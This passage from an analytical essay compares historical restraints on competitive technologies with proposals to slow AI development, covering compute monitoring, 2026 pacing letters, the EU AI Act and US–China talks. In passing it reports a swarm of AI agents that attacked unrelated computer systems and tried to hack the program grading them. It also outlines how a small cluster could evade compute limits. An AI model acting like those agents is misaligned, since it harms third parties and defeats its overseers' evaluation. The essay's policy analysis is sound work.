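| Eight-hour day | Uncertain, but widely feared | Faster machines and harder work | No | Nobody across borders | Britain and Germany never ratified the 1919 treaty |
| Child labour in the United States | Modest and shrinking | Adults and machines | Yes, by visiting the factory | Congress, once the Supreme Court agreed | In force since 1938, though some states are loosening their own rules |
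| Battleships | Supposedly decisive, but slow | Cruisers, carriers and submarines | The number of ships, but not their weight | Nobody, apart from the American threat to outbuild | Nearly fifteen years, until Japan left |
| Nuclear weapons | Overwhelming in 1945, smaller for latecomers | American protection, for allies | Usually, where inspectors could go | The great powers, selectively | Limits on spread since 1970, with one departure; the last US–Russian cap expired in 2026 |
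| Biological weapons | Small for most states | Nuclear weapons, for a few | Hardly ever | Nobody | In force since 1975, though the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| CFCs | Modest and falling | New chemicals, which regulation helped to create | Yes, but slowly | The members, through trade limits | Agreed in 1987 and still in force |

The column of advantages is the most informative. Most of the restraints that lasted required members to give up advantages that were small, slow to build or already shrinking. Britain lost more by giving up the slave trade, but even those losses built up over decades.

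### Explanations, and the cases that don't fit

Cheap substitutes helped to eliminate poisonous matches and CFCs, and in both cases governments acted once a substitute was on sale or expected soon. A substitute makes restraint easier, but somebody still has to want the restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons to fall back on when they agreed to give up biological ones, yet only the United States closed its programme. Britain gave up the slave trade even though it had no equally profitable way of growing sugar. Restraint can also become harder again, as it did in China when the legal alternative to CFC-11 became scarce.

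Restraints seem to last better when rivals can see a breach, but detection is not always enough, or always necessary. The battleship limits held far better than the eight-hour convention, under which no government could tell how long its neighbours' factories ran. However, inspectors caught North Korea understating its plutonium in the early 1990s, and it still tested a bomb in 2006. Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention seem to have complied, although hardly anyone could have caught them cheating. In the compliance condition, G < p × F + V, detection helps only if a cheat who is caught loses something (F), and it hardly matters when the gain from cheating (G) is close to zero.

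A government above the competitors can make restraint easy, as it did in Tokugawa Japan, but it doesn't always. The American states had one too, and Congress still needed 25 years to get a lasting child labour law past the Supreme Court. By contrast, ten countries with no common government ratified the match convention within eight years. A dominant power isn't reliable either. Britain, with the world's strongest navy, spent four decades chasing slave ships with little lasting effect until it threatened the Brazilian government. These cases weaken Bostrom's view that only a singleton can control competition, at least where most of the competitors would be glad to stop, but they weaken it much less where rivals would rather win.

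Limits on trade with non-members made it worthwhile to join the Montreal Protocol, and the import ban in the match convention did the same on a smaller scale. But both treaties dealt with products that were fairly cheap to replace, so nobody knows how large an advantage a trade penalty could outweigh. North Korea put up with much harsher sanctions to get its bomb. The naval treaties had no penalty clause but held for over a decade, because each government preferred the limits to a race.

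That preference can disappear when different people take charge, as happened in the Japanese navy. In Britain, committed abolitionists kept the patrols going through decades of failure. So G and V are whatever the people in power believe them to be. Committed campaigners are not always enough, and American reformers never got their child labour amendment. Campaigners are also not always the main force. The end of CFCs owed a good deal to chemical companies with new products to sell.

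None of these five conditions separates the successes from the failures. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and there are only eight cases, so no statistical method could estimate how much each condition contributes. The cases also aren't independent, because diplomats copy earlier treaties.

### Quick, overwhelming advantages

As Barnett and colleagues state it, the inevitability claim covers only technologies whose advantages are both quick and overwhelming. Two situations in the table clearly qualify: the atomic bomb in the 1940s and the modern rifle in Japan after 1853. Competition overcame both the 1946 American plan for international control of nuclear work and the shogunate's limits on guns.

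So none of the eight cases is a clear counterexample. But two cases are weak evidence for a law of history, especially since the Japanese government stopped trying to maintain the restraint almost as soon as it mattered.

The best candidates for a counterexample are countries that could have built nuclear weapons and didn't. Most had American protection, but Sweden and Switzerland had no treaty that promised it, and both still gave up the idea. However, a Swedish bomb, like any latecomer's, would have brought some safety but no overwhelming advantage.

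How quickly an advantage takes effect probably matters as much as how large it is. Rivals have time to respond, negotiate or find a substitute when an advantage develops slowly, as a lead in battleships does, but not when a new rifle can win this year's battle.

The historical evidence is much weaker for the broader argument that any society that accepts a handicap loses to those that don't. Britain did not lose its naval lead by suppressing the slave trade, and the ten-hour law did not ruin Lancashire's mills.

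### Nuclear power, cloning and edited embryos

People often cite civilian nuclear power as proof that societies can turn down a valuable technology. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which Rick Korzekwa wrote for the research group AI Impacts from case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, estimates that restricting nuclear power has sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars and led to thousands of deaths a year. Italy banned it, while safety oversight in the United States made plants ten times as expensive to build.

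Barnett and colleagues reply that coal, oil and gas were good substitutes for nuclear power. This is mostly right, but the restraint made the substitutes look better. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of new capacity by a steady fraction. Suppose that fraction is 20%, and a plant that costs 100 must get below 70 to compete with coal. One doubling brings the cost down to 80, and a second to 64. A country that stops building after the first doubling will conclude that nuclear power can't compete, although a second doubling would have made it cheaper than coal.

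A better reason to treat nuclear power as a weak test is that it is hard to say who was tempted. Cleaner air benefits everyone, but a power company can't charge for it. AI Impacts has the same doubt about challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster. These might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more. G is only what the party making the decision would gain, so it can be small even when the benefit to society is large.

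The group also notes, though the table omits it, that regulators and ethics boards take the blame when they approve something harmful and get little credit when they approve something good. Competition puts very little pressure on an ethics board because it loses nothing by refusing a trial, whereas a mill owner who was the only one to follow a safety rule lost customers. Perhaps restraints last longer when the people who decide are not competing.

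Human cloning is an even weaker test of restraint than nuclear power. A cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other, and it is not obvious what a country would gain from having a few thousand of them.

Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants inherit, would also take a long time to bring benefits, but some companies want to sell it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV, and he went to prison for three years. China has since made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. Japan passed a law in July 2026 with a maximum sentence of ten years, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited “Designer Babies”* (2026). For about a decade the US Congress has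 included a provision in its yearly spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* describes the same provision in the legislation for fiscal 2027.

These laws have so far faced little demand for embryo editing. Couples who risk passing on a disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so they need editing only if every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which found that this is probably the case for fewer than a dozen American births a year. The number is larger elsewhere, with perhaps 200 couples in India for one blood disorder and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease.

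The technique also doesn't work reliably yet. In 2026 a team at Columbia University used a more precise tool than He's to edit embryos that were not intended for pregnancy. Most of the embryos ended up with different DNA in different cells, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. A clinic can safely test only a few cells of an embryo, so it could not know whether the rest had been edited correctly.

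Enhancement would be a more serious test. Max Berry, who co-founded a biotechnology company, told a conference in 2025 that editing out disease had no real benefit and that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. Experts doubt that editing can deliver them, because so many genes affect intelligence. But if parents came to believe it could, they might start to compete, and families would face the kind of selection pressure that firms do. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the more likely users are people who would do it reluctantly.

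Several companies have tried to get round the bans or change them. Two, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, have shut down over money and internal conflict, according to a WIRED article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group. A third, Preventive, has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, the Wall Street Journal reported. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, now runs Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company wants to prove the benefits outweigh the risks. It says it will work only in the United States and within the law. But Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use unapproved treatments, as a way past the federal bar, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing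 Startup*.

Among American academics, restraint on embryo editing has depended on custom as much as law. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work and that the Columbia team may have broken it. Such agreements can collapse quickly. Climate scientists long avoided research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold, according to AI Impacts. But no country has deployed geoengineering, so restraint on using a technology can survive the loss of a taboo on researching it.

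### Three restraints that failed

Barnett and colleagues contrast these cases with three failures. Catholic monarchies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries tried to control the printing press with licences and censorship, but could not contain Protestantism. Smugglers defeated Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave the government a way to read encrypted messages, but encryption software spread over the internet anyway.

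All three restraints tried to hold back something that people could copy. A foreign mill needed only one set of drawings, and one copy of an encryption program could supply the whole world. Suppose 300 people know a secret design and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that all of them keep quiet is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a leak within the year is almost certain, even though nearly everyone is loyal. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also restricts exports, but it has done better because a country that gets hold of the drawings for an enrichment plant still needs specialised parts and materials.

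These failures are less damaging to the case for restraint than they look. Britain went on using its machines at home and was trying to keep that advantage to itself, so the foreigners who wanted the machines had no reason to cooperate. A shared restraint such as the Montreal Protocol at least offers its members something in return.

The printing press is also an odd example because licensing and censorship regulate a technology without giving it up, and Barnett and his co-authors concede that regulation may be possible. The controls failed only in some places. Protestantism took over much of northern Europe but gained few followers in Spain or Italy, though it is hard to say how much of that was due to censorship.

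### Which cases get counted

Barnett and colleagues picked failures to make their point, but other writers have collected successes. Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of new technology, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that restraint is more common than people think. Maas's long list includes radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, Soviet plans for an early internet, and a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed but nobody built, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

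Maas thinks even this list is too short, because abandoned weapons are less likely than new ones to be remembered, and some may never have been recorded. Historians who do find an abandoned project may assume that it would never have worked, since otherwise the government would have raced to build it. In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas makes a related point about much older societies, which may have turned down technologies without leaving a record. Even very large structures from that time have been lost. The Kushan rulers of what is now Peshawar built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall, and lightning burned them down so completely that we can only guess what they looked like.

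This is a fair argument, but it leaves open how large the missing advantages were. Most entries on Maas's list are also weak tests of restraint. A country that can already destroy any city gains little from a bomb that could destroy a continent. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them, so this was not a choice to forgo an advantage. The list also includes a 250-year Tokugawa "firearms ban", although Japanese villagers owned thousands of guns. Maas acknowledges that motives were mixed and that moral or safety concerns seem to have been decisive in only a few cases.

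AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has stricter criteria. It counts a case only if somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology and held back because it would harm others. But its researchers look for cases by brainstorming and asking around, then pick promising ones, so they are bound to find restraint. They have investigated three, and *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven others as plausible, including airships and fracking.

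Suppose governments have tried to restrain 100 tempting practices and succeeded with 20. An optimist could publish 15 of the successes and a pessimist 15 of the failures, and readers couldn't work out the 20% success rate from either list. This selection bias rules out any estimate of how often restraint works. It matters less for the inevitability claim, which says that restraint always fails under certain conditions, because one good counterexample would refute that claim regardless of how it was found.

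The bigger danger is misjudging what counts as a good counterexample, since people may have given up a practice because it no longer benefited them. It helps to ask whether the practice was still growing, whether its users fought to keep it, and whether outsiders went on profiting from it. The British slave trade meets all three criteria, but American child labour in 1938 fails the first because it had been shrinking for decades. Biological weapons are harder to classify because American and Soviet leaders seem to have disagreed about their military value.

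### Does a delay count?

Even a good counterexample may not settle the argument, because the two sides disagree about what restraint would have to achieve. For Barnett and colleagues, a barrier that eventually gives way has only delayed the inevitable. Maas defines restraint as withholding a technology indefinitely, but counts delays of decades or centuries as evidence for it. Drago objects that, over a long enough period, any failure to adopt something can be called a delay. The Aztecs, for example, put wheels on children's toys but never on carts. Wheeled transport eventually reached Mexico, but too late to help the Aztecs' porters.

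Some arithmetic supports Drago here. Suppose a restraint has a 2% chance of collapsing each year. The chance that it survives a century is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

and after three centuries it is about 0.2%. Almost any law or treaty will end if we wait long enough, so the fact that one ended tells us very little. The yearly risk is what matters, and it varied enormously between the eight cases.

A delay can also become permanent. If each year there is a 5% chance that someone develops a good substitute and a 2% chance that the restraint collapses, the substitute will come first about 70% of the time. After that, the restraint is much easier to maintain. Something like this happened with CFCs, although the chemical companies already knew roughly what the substitutes would be.

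But the time a restraint provides is useful only if people use it, and in geoengineering they mostly haven't. Opponents of experiments say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, and AI Impacts points out that this evidence is missing because opponents have stopped even small experiments. Such a restraint can last a long time without making anyone better prepared for its end.

The same issue is central to the dispute over edited embryos. Hurlbut credits the American spending-bill ban with allowing time for a public discussion, but thinks the discussion has a long way to go. Three professional bodies called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 and repeated their position that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, also want a moratorium of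 at least ten years, citing the lack of medical need as well as the risks. Yet the three bodies estimated that it would take "much more than a decade" to understand the risks fully, so they would presumably have to ask for an extension. Berry thought a well-funded team could implant an edited embryo abroad within two years.

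## How far the record applies to AI

Most of the eight restraints covered one product, one kind of weapon or one group of workers. AI is useful to nearly every industry and every army, so restraining it could mean giving up far more. It also changes faster than the restrained practices did and is easier to copy.

### AI and weapons compared

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan 2026) compares AI with three kinds of weapon that governments have already restricted:

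| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Do military and economic motives coincide? | Mainly military, beside a large civilian industry | Mainly military, beside civilian power | Yes |
| Can civilian and military work be separated? | To a limited extent | To a limited extent | No |
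| Verification | Inspectors for chemical weapons, none for biological | Materials can be observed | Difficult, though large-scale computing is partly visible |
| Cost to reputation | High | Mixed | Low, because leading brings prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High for leading models, lower for copying and using existing ones |
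| Time to agree on rules | Decades | Decades | Possibly shorter |

The ratings are Dasdan's own judgement, not measurements. The first three rows also overlap, since each mostly reflects the fact that the same AI systems serve companies and armies. But that fact matters a great deal, because if only one group agreed to hold back, the other would still want better AI, companies for profit and armies for security.

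Governments had a long time to deal with older weapons. Armies first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, and the treaty that abolished chemical weapons dates from 1993. Dasdan conjectures that AI will allow less time, because rules would have to be in place before anyone used a dangerous system. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, points out that in only four years, AI models went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. He describes political institutions as very slow by comparison.

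Copying is a problem because a trained model is a computer file, and anyone who steals it can run it without repeating the training. Secrecy may not help much. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, cites Toby Ord's argument that key ideas would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos, so rival teams would stay close behind.

Dasdan's rating of "none" for substitutes depends on what people are giving up. A country that renounced AI would have no comparable substitute, but a company that delays its next model by three months can still sell its current one, so it gives up only the difference between the two. G in the compliance condition is therefore much smaller for a delay than for a ban, unless those three months decide who wins.

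### Where AI may be easier to restrain

Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. An endorsement doesn't bind a company to slow down, but getting four companies to agree is still easier than policing hundreds of cotton mills. Dasdan's count of competitors is much larger because it includes universities, governments and businesses that only use AI.

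The leading companies also depend on large data centres and on specialised chips that only a few manufacturers can make. This gives inspectors something physical to look for, which they did not have under the eight-hour convention.

AI also differs in that the danger falls partly on the people who create it. Slave traders did not suffer what their captives suffered, and mill owners rarely lost fingers in the machinery. But Dasdan argues that a company that wins the race through haste is as likely as anyone else to be harmed if it loses control of its system. Amodei gives a small example in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears what a more capable swarm could do.

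If the danger is large enough, the competitors' incentives change. Suppose that in the two-mill example, accidents also wreck the owner's machines, so a mill that drops the safety rule alone earns £90 instead of £130. Each mill now earns more by keeping the rule (£100) if its neighbour does the same. If it expects the neighbour to drop the rule, it still does better by dropping it too (£80 instead of £60). Dasdan cites Katzke and Futerman's argument that the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma of this kind. An agreement would then depend mainly on verification, because the parties would need reassurance more than punishment.

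How far the record applies to AI depends on what the people in charge believe, and they disagree. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of the fears about AI that "this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Anyone who agrees with him will see the race to build AI as ordinary competition with ordinary stakes.

Amodei also argues that competition can raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible while skilled researchers are scarce, though Amodei's company benefits from the story.

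### How monitoring computing power would work

Several of the proposals in Hatz's review treat advanced chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium, an unusual material that a builder cannot do without. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a system of controls might work. (One of its authors is from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt.)

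Regulators would first set a limit, such as 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for training one model. Chipmakers would register every advanced chip, and sellers would check who their customers were. Inspectors would compare the register with the chips they found in data centres, and read the centres' logs to see how long the chips had run and on what scale. Governments could punish a breach by seizing chips or fining the owner. Some designs would also build the limit into the chip, which would stop working unless its licence was regularly renewed. This hardware is not ready for use.

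Inspectors would need the logs because a count of chips is not enough. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations a second reaches the limit in

10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 100,000 seconds

or about 28 hours. A cluster one hundredth of the size would take 116 days. A patient cheat could therefore use a cluster too small to attract attention and simply run it for longer.

Better methods also make any fixed limit go out of date. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, regulators set the limit at 10²⁶, and researchers halve the number needed each year. After four years, the system needs only

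10²⁷ ÷ 2⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵

which the rules allow. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, more and more harmless models will go over the limit. Sacks made this second complaint in October about a bill that Anthropic had drafted, which treated models above 10²⁵ operations as the most advanced. He said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point, but it is a reason to update the limit, not to do without one. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel of experts who could revise it quickly, and note that the European Commission can already change the threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of the European Parliament.

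Other gaps would be harder to close. Developers can use the same chips to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions, much as the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. Monitoring does little to stop people from running a copied model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. And a government can refuse to let inspectors in, as North Korea and Iran did.

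### Building, deploying and gradual replacement

People who want to restrain AI have at least three different things in mind, and the historical cases bear on them differently.

Preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI system is most like preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In both cases, few builders exist, they need unusual equipment, and a single failure could affect everyone. Limits on nuclear weapons kept the number of armed states low but did not stop the first states from building the bomb. If an AI system promised its owner a quick and overwhelming advantage, the inevitability claim would apply fully. But the scientists at Los Alamos expected their bomb to go off only when someone set it off, whereas the builders of an AI system might not be able to control it. That danger makes the system worth less to them, if they recognise it.

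The record is fairly encouraging for requiring safeguards on AI that companies sell. Such rules are more like banning white phosphorus from matches or requiring factories to fence their machinery. The company can still sell its product and only has to pay to make it safer. Regulators can test what is on sale, and the governments of large markets can bar products that fail.

War is the main exception. Dasdan reports that Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and expected to make more than 4.5 million in 2025. By one account, nine in ten strikes by exploding drones fail because the enemy jams the radio signal or the target is out of range. A drone that can steer itself to the target avoids both problems, and by late 2025 some Ukrainian drones could do so once they had locked on. Self-steering offers the sort of immediate advantage that ended Japan's controls on guns. No agreement limited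 drones in this war, so we cannot learn from it whether one would have held.

The slow replacement of human values has the fewest useful precedents. The closest is the spread of farming, which nobody organised to resist. A company that replaces its last human manager with a machine has not committed a breach that an inspector could report, and its customers may well be pleased. Making AI obedient would not solve this problem, because obedient systems would serve owners who still have to compete. The British campaign against the slave trade shows that a rich country can pay for a moral commitment for sixty years, but the abolitionists could point to ships and captives, and it is harder to campaign against many small conveniences.

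Agreements are least likely to protect leisure, privacy and human judgement, because losing these troubles only those who value them. A ruler or company that cares only about growth gains by refusing to sign, like the mill owner who did not mind injuries. Loss of control over AI, by contrast, threatens everybody, so even hostile governments might want relief from the race.

Others would then have to defend themselves or impose a penalty without consent. Hatz describes one such scheme, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states would deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the data centres needed for it. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites shows a risk of this approach, since Iran responded by shutting inspectors out.

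### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they turned to the government because no company can risk slowing down alone, which is much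 the same argument that Scottish bleachers made about working hours in 1860.

The American government had already shown that it could hold back a model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But officials acted under few published rules, so companies could not be sure their rivals would face the same treatment.

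In September Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government support because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it studying how to control current models. He at least specifies a use for the time, whereas opponents of geoengineering experiments have been criticized for gaining time and doing little with it.

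In November, Dario Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. Under the speed limits, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). On 1 December, Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. The next day, VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also asked for strict limits.

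Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning the companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. He had argued in September that the companies could slow down without the government's permission, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*.

Sacks's suspicion about motives is reasonable, but he seems to overestimate how much it proves. DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, and John Fielden's mills were already close to the ten-hour day he campaigned for, so both had a commercial interest in rules that turned out well. Congress could also reduce the danger of capture by exempting small firms. Sacks's other argument is stronger. Britain shortened its working hours without waiting for other countries and prospered, and AI companies may likewise be exaggerating how much they would lose by slowing down alone. But a company would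 lose much less from a short delay than from a long one, and if it kept delaying while its rivals did not, it would eventually lose its place among the leaders.

### Promises, bills and fines

OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, a small-scale test of whether a company can hold back despite competition. Competition evidently did not prevent the pause, though OpenAI itself chose when to stop and restart.

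On 29 September, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company could sign it and still keep evaluators away from its riskiest work.

Congress has been slower. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act in September. The bill that Sacks criticised in October was still a draft. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. If he is even roughly right, a law that took another year or two to come into force would arrive after the danger.

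The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August its Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with worldwide sales of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. That would hurt it less than losing the European market, and might be less than it expected to gain from a few months' lead.

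Like the match convention, these powers work best on products that cross a border. They are weaker against harm that occurs before a product goes on sale. OpenAI's swarm of agents, for example, attacked other systems while a program was still grading the agents' work. If the law does not cover that stage, the EU can inspect only the finished product.

### Talks with China

None of these measures directly limits what a Chinese company may train in China. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of a foreign rival that does not observe Amodei's proposed wait. Three 90-day waits would total 270 days, more than the whole lead. Politicians who fear China will count all 270 days as lost, though the real loss would probably be smaller, because a rival that learns from the leaders' models would also slow down somewhat.

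The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to a new round of discussions (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) and planned another exchange for November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess models before release and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

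Here are the year's attempts side by side:

| Attempt | Who is bound | Who checks | What a breach costs | Is China covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | It asks for an international effort |
| Amodei's November proposals | Leading AI companies, if Congress agrees | Auditors and embedded evaluators | The government could block training or release | No, though he wants separate talks |
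| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | OpenAI | No outside penalty | No |
| White House accord | Companies that signed, voluntarily | Outside evaluators, if a company lets them in | No fixed penalty | No |
| Bills in Congress | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | No |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer models in Europe | The European Commission | Fines and loss of market access | Only models offered in Europe |
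| US–China channel | The two governments, loosely | Nobody | Nothing | Yes |

None of the attempts with real penalties covers training in China. Only one attempt includes China, and it has no penalty. An agreement that included China and had real penalties would face the problem that caused the American plan of 1946 for international control of nuclear work to fail. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues which concludes that the Soviet Union saw that plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it preserves one country's lead. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting its supply of chips, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His approach may be wise, but China has an obvious reason to object to it, as Japan did to the ratio of battleships.

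Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that mistrust already hinders the smaller step of sharing warnings. A warning system could still be useful, because neither country has to slow down to join it. Argentina and Brazil began by showing each other their enrichment plants and set up joint inspections only later.
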